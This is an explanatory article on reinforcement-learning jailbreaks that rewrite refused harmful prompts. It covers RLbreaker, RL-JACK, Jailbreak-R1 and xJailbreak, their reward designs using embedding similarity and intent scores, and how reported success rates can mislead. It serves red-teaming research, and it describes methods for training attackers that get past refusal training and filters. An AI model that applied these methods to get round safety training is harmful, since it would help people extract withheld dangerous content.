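# Reinforcement-learning jailbreaks that rewrite harmful prompts, and the use of embeddings to preserve intent

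## What is a black-box jailbreak that rewrites the prompt?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce output its developer trained it to withhold. In one family of jailbreaks, the attacker rewords a harmful request that the model refused, sends the new version, reads the reply and tries again. Researchers have automated this trial and error with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program uses numerical rewards to improve its choices. The attack is "black-box" when the attacker can see only the model's replies. A rewording counts as a jailbreak only if it still asks for the same thing as the original request, which is hard to check.

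### Refusal training

A language model gets its general abilities by learning to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, some of it harmful. Developers then adjust its behaviour, and a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes two usual steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Refusal training applies these methods to harmful requests and rewards the model for declining them.

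*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes refusal training as a binary decision about the prompt. The model should comply fully if the prompt is safe and refuse if it is unsafe. This works well against openly malicious requests, but its weakness is that the decision depends on the intent that the wording conveys. The paper compares two prompts that ask for exactly the same information. OpenAI's o3, a model with refusal training, answered one and refused the other. Rewriting attacks search for a wording that the model will answer when it would refuse the original.

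OpenAI addressed this by training models to judge whether their answer is safe, rather than whether the request is. In this "safe-completion" training, which went into GPT-5 in August 2025, each answer gets a safety score between 0 and 1 and a separate helpfulness score. The reward is the product of the two, so a plainly unsafe answer gets no reward, even if the request sounded innocent. In a controlled comparison on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, Yuan and colleagues found safer behaviour on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about the same safety on openly malicious ones. However, *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models towards constructive answers, still describes refusal as the most common way of preventing harmful output.

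### What the attacker can see

NIST classifies jailbreaking as a type of direct prompting attack whose aim is misuse, which means getting around restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its outputs. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's architecture and its weights, the numbers set by training. The attacker can use the weights to compute gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would shift the output, and follow them towards a successful prompt. A black-box attacker has only query access, which means sending prompts and reading the replies. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

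NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary customers use. White-box tests are still useful for measuring how well a system withstands the worst case.

In a black-box attack, a refusal reads much the same whether the model was close to answering or far from it, so the attacker learns very little from most failed attempts. However, only the model under attack is a black box. The attacker runs every other component and can inspect how it works.

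### One request and four roles

Suppose someone wants a piece of restricted information, X. The original prompt asks for X in plain words, and the target model (the language model under attack) refuses.

The agent is the part that learns, and in many designs it is a small neural network that writes no text. It receives a numerical description of the current state and picks one of a fixed set of ways to change the prompt. A second language model, the helper model, makes the change, and the rewritten prompt goes to the target model. A judge, which is another language model or a classifier, then scores the target's reply and sometimes the rewritten prompt as well. The agent receives this score as a reward and makes its next attempt. The round ends when the judge marks an attempt as successful or the agent runs out of attempts.

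*A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of this form but replaces the judge with a formula that compares texts. In other designs, one language model fills the first two roles, both deciding on the prompt and writing it. When the roles are separate, the helper model already writes fluent text, so the agent only has to learn which change to ask for, a much smaller problem than learning to write.

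### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, the situation an agent is in is called the state. The agent takes an action and then receives a reward, which is a single number. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward over a whole sequence of actions, called an episode, and not just at the next step.

Later rewards usually count for less than early ones. If γ (gamma) is a discount rate between 0 and 1, the quantity that the agent tries to maximise is

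G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the first reward, R₂ the second and so on. Take γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that succeeds at once has a return of 1. If it fails twice and succeeds on the third attempt, the return is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. Discounting therefore favours policies that succeed in few steps, which for a black-box attacker means few queries.

Reinforcement learning suits a black-box attack because the agent needs only the reward's value, not its gradient with respect to the target model's weights. The agent tries actions, then makes those that did better than expected more probable and the others less probable. The amount by which an action did better than expected is called its "advantage".

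Two training algorithms recur in the literature on jailbreaks. One is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced. PPO limits how much the agent gains from changing its policy in one update. Once an action that did well has become, say, 1.2 times as probable as before, making it even more probable brings no further gain. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, training with the limit at 1.2 averaged 0.82, while training without any limit averaged −0.39.

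PPO normally trains a second network to estimate what reward to expect. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, drops that network and compares each output with a group of others that the model produced for the same question:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of four attempts earn 1 and two earn 0, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the successes get +1 and the failures get −1. If all four fail, every difference from the average is zero and the agent learns nothing from the comparison. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on that training method, notes that GRPO saves memory but often uses far more samples per prompt. In a black-box attack, each of those samples is another query to the target model.

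### Why researchers build attackers

Red teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and for years people did it by hand. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) wanted to find failures before users did. They cited Tay as a warning, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew after hostile users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. Because human testers are expensive and can think of only a limited number of questions, the researchers had one language model write the questions, a target model answer them and a classifier flag the offensive answers. They assumed no access to the internals of the target model or the classifier.

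Perez and colleagues attacked a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. Before they trained the attacker, 3.7% of the half a million questions it generated (18,444) drew offensive replies. They then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, giving it a higher reward when a classifier rated the chatbot's reply as more likely to be offensive. After this training, more than 40% of its questions drew offensive replies.

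In the run that reached 40%, the attacker found one pattern that worked and kept using it, so 78% of the questions contained the same word. Perez and colleagues had foreseen this loss of variety and included a penalty for drifting too far from the attacker's starting behaviour. A stronger penalty lowered the success rate, but the questions were then roughly as varied, and as hard for the chatbot, as those written by paid human adversaries. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) still faults the method for "mode collapse", the tendency to repeat a few successful patterns.

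Mohammedalamen and colleagues describe this as one of the first cases of training an attacker by reinforcement learning. Most later work used PPO to fine-tune an attacking language model, and some recent work uses GRPO. A separate line of work trains an agent to guide a search through possible prompts, while the helper model writes them. The stated purpose is still to find weaknesses so that developers can repair them, but testing now continues after release. Mohammedalamen and colleagues attacked models whose weights are already public, both alone and behind separate filters that screen prompts and replies.

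### The rewritten prompt must still ask for the same thing

The 2022 experiment was easier than later work in one respect, because its attacker wrote questions from scratch and any question would do. The only constraints on the output were a penalty for drifting from the attacker's starting behaviour and a requirement to include a question mark. A rewriting attack starts from a particular request, which gives the attacker a way to cheat.

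If the agent earns a reward whenever the target model does not refuse, it can earn the full reward without jailbreaking the model. For example, it could rewrite the request for X as a question about the history of X, which is in any encyclopedia. The target model would be right to answer, and the attacker would learn nothing that the model was meant to withhold, because the rewritten prompt is a different, harmless question.

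Training makes intent drift likely, because changing the subject is usually the easiest way to avoid a refusal, and the agent learns to do whatever is rewarded. This is an old problem in reinforcement learning, where a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may take them and lose the game. In principle, the remedy is to add the missing requirement to the reward. xJailbreak, for example, includes a term for preserving intent, meaning what the request seeks to obtain, whatever its wording. But preserving intent conflicts with avoiding refusal, because a prompt very close to the original will probably be refused too, and moving further from it increases the risk of drift. The attack success rate is the share of original prompts on which an attack succeeds under some stated rule, so how meaningful it is depends on how that rule treats drift.

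Someone, or something, therefore has to measure whether two texts mean the same. Counting shared words does not work, since a good paraphrase may share hardly any. The common alternative is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. A neural network produces the list, and its training places texts with similar meanings close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

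cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3). The top is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and each vector has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96, which means they point in nearly the same direction. For a and c = (4, −3), the top is 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0 and the vectors are at right angles. Similarity depends only on direction, so the vector (6, 8), which points the same way as a but is twice as long, has a similarity to a of exactly 1.

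Attacks use this measure to compare the rewritten prompt with the original (prompt similarity) or the target model's reply with a reference answer to the original prompt (response similarity). Mohammedalamen and colleagues replace the judge in their loop with response similarity, which they call a proxy.

Its quality as a proxy depends on the embeddings. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) made the method practical. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences with BERT, a leading language network of the time, had required running it on every possible pair, which took about 65 hours. Using one embedding per sentence cut this to about five seconds. Reimers and Gurevych also compared cosine similarity with human ratings on seven collections of sentence pairs. Versions of the network that were not trained on such ratings had average rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.77, where 1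 would mean that the network and the people put all pairs in the same order.

A harder test used arguments from online debates, which counted as similar only if both their claims and their reasons were similar. On debate topics absent from training, the correlation was between 0.51 and 0.53. A version of BERT that processed both arguments together did better, at 0.57 to 0.60. Reimers and Gurevych attribute the gap to that network's ability to compare two texts word by word, whereas an embedding model must encode each text separately. Judging whether two prompts have the same intent seems closer to the debate task than to rating everyday sentences, since a small change in wording can keep the topic but change what the person asking would get.

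## How does rewriting a prompt become a reinforcement-learning problem?

Reinforcement learning needs a state, a set of actions and a reward, all of which must be defined before it can be used to rewrite prompts. *When LLM Meets DRL* (Chen, Nie and colleagues, 2024) defines all three for an attack called RLbreaker. The models it targeted, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are long out of date, but later attacks and studies have kept much of its design.

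### The decision process

RLbreaker treats jailbreaking as a search for a prompt p that maximizes K(q, u), a measure of whether the target model's reply u answers the harmful question q. Many earlier black-box attacks used genetic methods, which change prompts at random and keep the ones that score best. RLbreaker replaces the random choice with an agent that learns which change to make next.

The formal description is a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

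- The states, S. A text encoder Φ (a network that produces embeddings) turns the current prompt into an embedding Φ(p), and this is what the agent sees.
- The actions, A. RLbreaker has five, each a general kind of edit. The agent is a small network that gives every edit a probability and then draws one.
- The transition function, T, which leads from the current state and action to the next state. Here the helper model carries out the edit, and the embedding of the new prompt becomes the next state.
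- The reward, R, a number computed from the target model's reply to the new prompt.
- The discount rate, γ.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Nobody can write T down, because it depends on what the helper model produces, so the agent has to learn by trying actions and seeing what follows. It aims for the highest expected return over an episode, which ends when the reward passes a threshold, counted as success, or when the agent runs out of steps.

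Chen and colleagues train the agent with PPO but leave out the second network, which estimates the expected reward, because they argue that a poor estimate would do more harm than none. Training therefore weights each action by its full return instead of its advantage, which is the return minus the expected reward.

The choice of actions determines the size of the search. *RL-JACK* (Chen, Nie and colleagues, 2024), which describes a related attack by the same group, illustrates this with a calculation. If the agent wrote a ten-token prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, from a vocabulary of 60,000, there would be 60,000¹⁰ possible prompts, or about 6 × 10⁴⁷. RL-JACK's agent instead chooses among ten kinds of edit for at most five steps, which gives 10⁵ = 100,000 sequences. When the researchers tried an agent that added tokens one by one, its success rate was zero on both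 models they tested.

Giving the agent more edits to choose from does not necessarily help. Mohammedalamen and colleagues rebuilt RLbreaker to study its parts, and doubled the number of actions from five to ten. The agent did worse with the same amount of training, probably because it had more actions to try in the same number of attempts.

RLbreaker edits only the text around the harmful question, so the question stays in the prompt word for word. This is a crude protection against intent drift, since the surrounding text can still change how the target model interprets the question. RL-JACK has less protection because the helper model writes the whole prompt and may not keep the question's original wording.

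The state also omits the target model's reply and any record of earlier attempts. Chen and colleagues left out the reply because replies are long and would take a lot of computation to process, so the agent learns about them only through the reward. *TrailBlazer* (Yoon, Qian and colleagues, 2026) kept RLbreaker's actions and reward but added recent prompts, edits, rewards and features of the replies to the state. On 156 requests that the agent had not trained on, judged success rose from 37.2% to 95.5% against Llama 3.2 11B and from 4.5% to 85.3% against OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. Against Gemma 3 12B, where success was already 98.7%, it rose to 100%. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these figures.

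### Training the model that writes the prompt

The other approach is to drop the separate agent and train the language model that does the writing. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-R1*, did this with a model of 7 billion parameters. If x is the original request, y the prompt that the model writes and z the target model's reply, training maximises

E[R(x, y, z)] − β · KL

where E is the average over requests and prompts. The KL term measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty. Perez and colleagues used the same kind of penalty in 2022 to preserve variety.

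Every token is now an action, which creates the huge search space that RLbreaker avoids. Guo and colleagues could search it because a trained language model already puts nearly all its probability on fluent text. They also fine-tuned the model on 2,000 examples of attack prompts before reinforcement learning began. Without those examples, the average success rate across eight target models was 55.9%, compared with 65.2% for the full method, and the prompts were less varied.

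Each episode is a single prompt, so the model, unlike an RLbreaker agent, cannot revise its prompt after seeing the reply. Guo and colleagues list this among the method's limitations. Training uses GRPO, which compares prompts in groups.

A model that is free to write anything is also free to change the subject. Guo and colleagues found that prompts easily became inconsistent with the request, and they dealt with this directly. A small classifier, which learned from about 7,000 examples labelled by GPT-4, reads the request and the prompt and returns 1 if they have the same aim and 0 if not. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, the target model plays no part at all. The reward is

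R = consistency + diversity

where consistency is the classifier's verdict, and diversity depends on how much the prompt differs from the others in its group. A prompt that fails the intent check gets zero for both, so the model cannot earn variety points by wandering off.

In the next stage, a prompt gets a reward of 1 plus its diversity score if a judge rates the attack as successful, and 0 otherwise. The intent check now affects only the diversity score, which is at most about 1. A prompt that fails the check can therefore still get a reward of 1, so preventing drift from the original intent depends mostly on the judge.

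Rare success was a problem here too, because GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt in a group fails. Guo and colleagues therefore began with copies of a target model whose safety training they had weakened, then moved on to stronger copies as training progressed. Without this step, rewards did not rise steadily. Weakening a model requires access to its weights, so the training was not black-box, but the finished attacker needed only the target's replies when the researchers tested it on commercial models.

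### Why "refused or not" is a weak reward

The simplest reward for a rewriting agent is 1 if the reply contains no stock refusal phrases. Chen and colleagues give two reasons against this reward in the RL-JACK paper.

One difficulty is that the reward is sparse, meaning almost always zero. If one prompt in 1,000 gets past the target model and the agent has five attempts per episode, it will succeed about once every 200 episodes. With so little to learn from, its search may be little better than random.

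The other reason is that a reply without a refusal may not answer the question. In Chen and colleagues' example, someone asks how to develop an app that encourages dangerous driving, and the model replies with steps for an app that promotes healthy lifestyles. The agent would still get the full reward. A classifier for harmful content would catch this case but miss a harmful reply that has nothing to do with the question. Phrase matching can also miss an answer. Llama 2 7B sometimes began to answer a harmful question and then added words of refusal, and the check counted these replies as failures.

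Chen and colleagues trained one agent with a reward for avoiding refusal phrases and another with their own graded reward, based on response similarity. They then measured how often the replies contained no refusal phrase. On Vicuna-7B, the first agent scored 69.7% and the second 89.7%. On Llama 2 70B, they scored 40.3% and 62.5%. The first agent scored at least 20 points lower on both models, even though it had trained on exactly that measure. This is good evidence that a graded reward makes learning easier, but weaker evidence that the grades measure the right thing.

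### Comparing the reply with a reference answer

RLbreaker and RL-JACK use the same graded reward. For every training question, the researchers first get a reference answer û from a version of Vicuna-7B that has had no safety training. The reward for a reply u is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings:

r = cos(Φ(u), Φ(û))

Replies should score higher when their content is closer to the reference. The comparison is also cheaper than having a language model judge every reply during training, which Chen and colleagues considered but rejected because of the cost. They used judges only to test the finished agents, with GPT-4 judging RLbreaker and GPT-3.5 judging RL-JACK.

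This formula does not include the rewritten prompt. The agent's reward depends on the target model's reply, so the prompt affects the reward only through that reply. One reasonable argument for leaving the prompt out is that an attacker wants an answer, and if the reply contains it, the exact meaning of the prompt hardly matters. An agent that changes the subject should also lose reward, because the reply will change too.

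However, this indirect check works only if the similarity score falls far enough when the subject changes. When the request for X becomes a question about the history of X, the target model gives a harmless answer, but that answer is on the same topic as the reference and probably uses many of the same words. It may well score lower than a real answer, but nothing in the formula makes its score zero. The agent can also lose reward for a success if the prompt keeps the intent but the model gives a correct answer by a different route from the reference. Chen and colleagues acknowledge these false negatives. Because neither problem is visible from the score alone, some attacks, including xJailbreak, also score the rewritten prompt.

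The range of the score is another difficulty. Chen and colleagues report that a plain refusal already has a similarity of about 0.6 to a reference answer. In their tests with a filter that rejects unnatural-looking prompts, several rival attacks never succeeded, yet their average similarity was 0.600. A reply that scores 0.8 therefore earns only a third more reward than a refusal. The reward is dense in that it is never zero, but only the narrow range above about 0.6 separates failure from success.

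This also makes average similarity a poor measure of an attack. The RLbreaker paper reports both similarity and GPT-4's verdicts for several attacks, and the two often disagree. Against Llama 2 70B, PAIR, in which a language model revises its own prompts, had an average similarity of 0.70, but GPT-4 judged only 0.9% of its attempts successful. RLbreaker had a similarity of 0.80 and a judged success rate of 52.5%. Against Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, GPTFuzzer, which uses the genetic method, had a higher similarity than RLbreaker (0.79 to 0.75) but a lower judged success rate (57% to 100%). Chen and colleagues suggest that Mixtral answered the questions differently from the reference answers.

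Judged success rates also need careful interpretation. The RL-JACK and RLbreaker papers both tested GPTFuzzer on GPT-3.5 and report the same average similarity, 0.6856, which suggests that they scored the same replies. Yet the judged success rate is 59.7% in the RL-JACK paper and 10.3% in the RLbreaker paper. The RL-JACK paper used GPT-3.5 to judge whether a reply was relevant to the question, while the RLbreaker paper used GPT-4 to judge whether the reply answered it.

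### A test with a control group

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret unless we know how often the target model would have answered the original prompt. Mohammedalamen and colleagues point out that RLbreaker's experiments, which compared it with other attacks, did not include this control. They added it by sending unmodified harmful prompts through the same system. They then trained agents against four open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, using five training runs per model, each from a different random starting point, and reported 95% confidence intervals.

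The two rewards tested are both based on response similarity. The dense reward is the similarity itself, and the sparse reward is given only when similarity is above 0.7. An attack counts as successful if similarity reaches 0.7 and the reply contains no words from a list of refusal words.

| Target model | Unmodified prompts | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.8% (1.8–25.6) | 32.4% (26.5–38.2) | 36.8% (35.2–38.4) |
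| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% (16.3–33.7) | 31.4% (28.8–34.0) | 35.2% (33.8–36.6) |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.3% (3.1–29.4) | 63.1% (57.2–69.0) | 46.4% (44.6–48.2) |
| Tiny Aya | 38.8% (28.2–49.3) | 59.2% (54.5–64.0) | 49.4% (47.4–51.3) |

Some of these results look weaker when compared with the control, in which the prompts were left unmodified. The attack clearly works against Qwen3-4B, where the sparse reward raises success from 16.3% to 63.1%. Against Llama-3.2-3B, the best agent reached a success rate of 35.2%, but 25.0% of the unmodified prompts also counted as successes. The sparse agent's rate of 31.4% on that model could be chance, since its interval overlaps almost completely with the control's. On Tiny Aya, nearly 39% of the prompts counted as successes without any rewriting.

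The only clear differences between the two rewards in the table favour the sparse reward, although the paper's abstract lists dense rewards, along with longer episodes, as the main drivers of success. On Qwen3-4B and Tiny Aya, the sparse reward has the higher average, and the intervals are well apart. The dense reward has the higher average on the two Llama models, but the intervals overlap on both.

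The case for dense rewards is stronger when the target model has separate safeguards. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues put filters before and after each model to block harmful prompts and replies, dense rewards did better in every combination of model and filter, although these agents had a shorter training run. This fits the argument about sparse rewards, since a filter that blocks nearly everything leaves an agent trained on sparse rewards with almost nothing to learn from.

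To explain the results without filters, Mohammedalamen and colleagues similarly suggest that sparse rewards fail against models that refuse more often. Their control does not support this explanation. Unmodified prompts succeeded less often on Qwen3-4B (16.3%) than on Llama-3.2-3B (25.0%), so Qwen3-4B was the harder target by this measure, yet the sparse reward did best there. However, the intervals are wide, so the order could be due to chance.

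The way the paper measures success may be a simpler explanation. Its appendix defines the sparse reward as the share of questions on which similarity passes 0.7 and the reply has no refusal words. This is almost exactly the success rate in the table, so the sparse agent was trained on nearly the same measure used to evaluate it. The dense agent's reward was less closely related to the success rate, and the paper describes it inconsistently. The main text describes the average similarity over a batch of questions, while the formula in the appendix divides the highest similarity in the batch by the length of the episode. Under the appendix formula, the agent would have no incentive to improve any reply but the best one, which would hold down a success rate that counts them all.

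The claim about longer episodes holds for half of the models. Agents attacking the two Llama models did better with more than RLbreaker's five steps. Qwen3-4B was most vulnerable to short episodes, and Tiny Aya showed little difference.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues did not have an independent judge check any of these successes. They left out language-model judges because other studies had found them unreliable under attack, so the same similarity score is both the reward and the measure of success. That score depends on reference answers from a model without safety training, but the researchers warn in a footnote that some of these may still be refusals. If a reference answer is a refusal, a target model that also refuses will resemble it closely, and its refusal will count as a successful jailbreak if it contains none of the listed refusal words. The dense reward, as the paper defines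 it, does not include a check for refusal words, so on such questions the agent would earn the most reward when the target model refused.

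## What does xJailbreak reward, and which part of it keeps the intent?

RLbreaker and RL-JACK base their reward on the target model's reply and never score the rewritten prompt. *xJailbreak* (Lee, Ni and colleagues, 2025) also trains an agent by PPO to choose among ten kinds of edit, but bases its reward on the prompt alone. One part of the reward, the borderline score, measures how far the prompt's embedding lies towards a region where harmless prompts cluster. The other part, the intent score, is a language model's rating of whether the new prompt still asks for the same thing as the original.

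Only the intent score guards against intent drift. The borderline score rewards moving the prompt's embedding away from the original's, whether or not the rewrite keeps the same meaning.

### Where a model places harmful prompts

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token in a prompt. The last token's hidden state draws on everything before it, so researchers often use it as an embedding of the whole prompt. Reimers and Gurevych trained their sentence embeddings to put texts with similar meanings close together, but the hidden state was not trained to do this. It holds the information the model uses to produce its next token, which in a chat model may include whether the request looks harmful.

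xJailbreak is based on an observation from a study of a defence, *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024). Developers often place a safety prompt, a standing instruction about acceptable behaviour, before the user's message. Zheng and colleagues asked why this makes models refuse harmful requests more often. The safety prompt might help the model recognise harm, or the model might already recognise harm and the safety prompt might make it more likely to refuse.

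To find out, they needed harmful and harmless questions that differed in little else. If the harmful ones were longer, for example, a gap between the two groups might only reflect length. They had GPT-3.5 write pairs of "how to" questions, one harmful and one harmless, that used the same verb. They discarded pairs whose harmless question GPT-3.5 refused to answer, checked the rest by hand and matched the lengths. This left 100 questions of each kind, averaging 14.0 and 13.8 tokens.

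They gave the questions to eight chat models of about 7 billion parameters and recorded the last token's hidden state in the final layer. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, reduced each hidden state to two numbers for plotting. The harmful and harmless questions fell largely on opposite sides of a straight line. Adding a safety prompt did not noticeably widen the gap, so the models' hidden states already differed between the two kinds of question without one.

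Models that could tell harmful questions from harmless ones did not always refuse the harmful ones. Without a safety prompt, Llama 2 complied with none of the harmful questions and OpenChat 3.5 complied with 67%. Llama 2's official safety prompt reduced OpenChat's figure to 12%, but it also raised Llama 2's refusals of harmless questions from 4% to 21%. Zheng and colleagues therefore fitted two separate boundaries, one between harmful and harmless questions and one between questions the model tended to refuse and those it tended to answer. xJailbreak uses only the distinction between harmful and harmless.

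Other groups have found the same separation with different prompts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Jailbreaking for Large Language Models*, wrote 90 pairs of questions with similar sentence structure. The questions in one pair differ by a single verb, so one is about pampering a dog and the other is about poisoning it. The malicious and benign questions formed distinct clusters in the hidden states of Llama 2 7B.

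The clusters are more distinct in some models than in others. In *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, Lin, He and colleagues (2024) reused Zheng's 200 questions and measured how much of the variation among hidden states came from the difference between the two groups. They found that it was at least 43% for Llama 2 7B but only 8% for Google's Gemma 7B. They attribute Gemma's weak separation to a lack of explicit safety training.

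### The borderline score

Lee and colleagues followed Zheng's approach, using 100 malicious and 100 benign prompts that were similarly worded. Their embeddings come from the last layer of a version of Llama 3 8B altered to rarely refuse. The attacker runs this model, so the attack remains black-box.

H is the average embedding of the malicious prompts, and B is the average embedding of the benign prompts. Their midpoint is M = (H + B)/2. The borderline is the flat surface through M perpendicular to the line from H to B, so every point on it is equally far from H and B.

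A new prompt has an embedding N. Two vectors fix its position relative to the borderline:

V_c = B − H  and  V_n = N − M

The first runs from the harmful centre to the harmless one, and the second from the midpoint to the new prompt. Projecting V_n onto the direction of V_c gives (V_c · V_n)/‖V_c‖, which is the prompt's distance from the borderline, with a minus sign if it lies on the harmful side. The units of an embedding mean little by themselves, so the formula divides this distance by half the distance between the centres:

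d̄ = 2(V_c · V_n) / ‖V_c‖²

On this scale H is at −1, the borderline at 0 and B at 1. A prompt can lie beyond either centre, so a logarithm compresses large values:

r_d = log(1 + d̄) if d̄ ≥ 0, and r_d = −log(1 − d̄) if d̄ < 0

With natural logarithms, a prompt at B scores 0.69 and one at H scores −0.69. A prompt would have to be three times as far from the borderline as B is to score twice as much.

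As a two-dimensional example, let H = (0, 0) and B = (4, 0), so that M = (2, 0) and V_c = (4, 0). A prompt at N = (3, 1) has V_n = (1, 1). Then V_c · V_n = 4, so d̄ = 2 × 4/16 = 0.5 and r_d = log 1.5 = 0.41.

The second coordinate had no effect on the result because the score measures movement in only one direction. A prompt at (3, 50) would also score 0.41. The real embeddings have 4,096 numbers, and two prompts with very different embeddings can get the same borderline score.

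Lee and colleagues support the idea of a borderline with a t-SNE chart of their 200 prompts, in which the two groups are clearly separate. t-SNE keeps near neighbours together but distorts longer distances and directions, so the chart can show that the groups are distinct, but not that a flat surface halfway between their centres divides them well. Zheng's charts are better evidence for that, because principal component analysis does not bend the space and the boundary fitted to it was a straight line, but they came from other models.

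### Adding the intent score

A language model assigns the intent score, r_i, by comparing the intent of the rewritten prompt with that of the original. It gives 1 if the intents are very similar, 0 if they are somewhat related and −1 if they are unrelated. It always compares the rewrite with the original prompt, not the previous rewrite, so a series of small changes should not add up to a large one unnoticed.

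The reward is a weighted sum of the two scores:

r = αr_d + (1 − α)r_i

Lee and colleagues set α to 0.2, so the intent score has four times the weight of the borderline score. In the toy example, the prompt at (3, 1) gets a reward of 0.2 × 0.41 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.88 if it keeps its intent. The table gives the reward for other positions and ratings.

| Position of the prompt | Intent very similar | Somewhat related | Unrelated |
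|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful centre H, (0, 0) | 0.66 | −0.14 | −0.94 |
| Midpoint M, (2, 0) | 0.80 | 0.00 | −0.80 |
| (3, 1) | 0.88 | 0.08 | −0.72 |
| Harmless centre B, (4, 0) | 0.94 | 0.14 | −0.66 |

Moving from H to B adds 0.28 to the reward, while a drop in the rating from "very similar" to "somewhat related" subtracts 0.80. An agent that maximizes this reward should therefore never accept a lower intent rating to move towards B. Among prompts with the same rating, it should choose those further towards the harmless side.

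The top left entry is the reward for a prompt that keeps its intent and stays at the harmful centre. An original prompt sent back unchanged keeps its intent and would typically lie near that centre, so its reward would be about 0.66. That is 70% of the reward for a perfect rewrite at B, even though the target model would probably refuse the unchanged prompt.

### The embedding term does not know the original prompt

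The abstract of the xJailbreak paper describes a method based on "embedding proximity between benign and malicious prompts" and adds that this approach "ensures that the rewritten prompts closely align with the intent of the original". The formulas support this claim only if "this approach" means the whole method, including the intent score, but a reader could easily conclude that the embeddings preserve the intent.

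The borderline score does not include the original prompt. H is an average over 100 prompts that ask for different things, so the score is the same function of N whichever request the attacker starts from. A higher score means the rewritten prompt looks more like a typical harmless question to one particular model, so turning the request into a harmless question could raise the score efficiently.

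When the request for X drifts into a question about the history of X, its embedding probably lands well inside the harmless region, and if it reaches B, the borderline term adds 0.14. The rating stops the agent from drifting this way. If the new question is rated "somewhat related", the total is 0.14, much less than the 0.66 for an original left at H. If the rating model wrongly rates the new question as having the same intent, the total is 0.94, the highest in the table. The embedding term cannot detect this error, and here it adds to the reward.

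Lin and colleagues had the same problem when they tested whether moving prompts in the harmless direction makes jailbreaks succeed more often. In preliminary trials, this objective alone gave them no control over meaning, and if the prompt changed too much, the model gave an unrelated reply. To address this, they limited how long the optimisation ran and used a classifier to check replies, so here too something other than the embedding direction had to protect the intent.

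xJailbreak does not penalise the distance between N and the embedding of the original prompt. Such a penalty could in principle help to preserve intent, but it would often oppose the borderline score, because most original prompts presumably start on the harmful side and that score rewards leaving it.

Preserving intent therefore depends on the rating model, which is the same altered Llama 3 8B that produces the rewritten prompts and their embeddings. If the model misinterprets a request when rewriting it, it may make the same mistake when comparing the two versions.

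### Nothing in the reward depends on the reply

xJailbreak sends the rewritten prompt to the target model. Lee and colleagues check the reply for refusal phrases and use the altered Llama model to judge whether the reply answers the request. These checks and the intent rating determine whether an attack counts as a success. However, the agent's reward is only the weighted sum of the borderline and intent scores, so a prompt that the target refuses can receive the same reward as one that it answers.

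Because the reward leaves out the target's reply, every prompt gets a graded score even when the target refuses everything. The agent therefore avoids the sparse rewards that Chen and colleagues wanted to escape. The reward also needs no reference answers, so it avoids the errors that arose in RLbreaker from comparing replies with them.

The drawback is that the agent receives no information about the target model. Its state is the prompt's embedding, its actions are edits by the helper model, and its reward comes from the altered Llama. Lee and colleagues trained their agents with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the target, but if the reward works as described and every episode has a fixed length, a different target would have produced the same agent, apart from chance. The agent learns to make a prompt look harmless to Llama while Llama still rates the intent as the same. Whether another model then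 answers depends on how well the harmless direction in one model predicts behaviour in another.

xJailbreak says that a fixed number of steps is necessary to keep training from collapsing, but doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that rewards accumulate over the episode. In the toy example, a prompt that keeps its intent receives between 0.66 and 0.94 at every step. If success ended the episode, the agent would lose all the later rewards, so it would get a higher total by avoiding success. RLbreaker can end its episodes at success because its reward is highest for the replies that count as successful.

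### Does crossing the borderline get an answer?

Without the reply in the reward, the method relies on the claim that prompts on the harmless side are more likely to get an answer. Lee and colleagues cite Zheng's paper for this, but its findings only partly support it. OpenChat 3.5 separated harmful questions from harmless ones but still answered most of the harmful ones. Refusals instead tracked the second boundary, which Zheng and colleagues had fitted to them.

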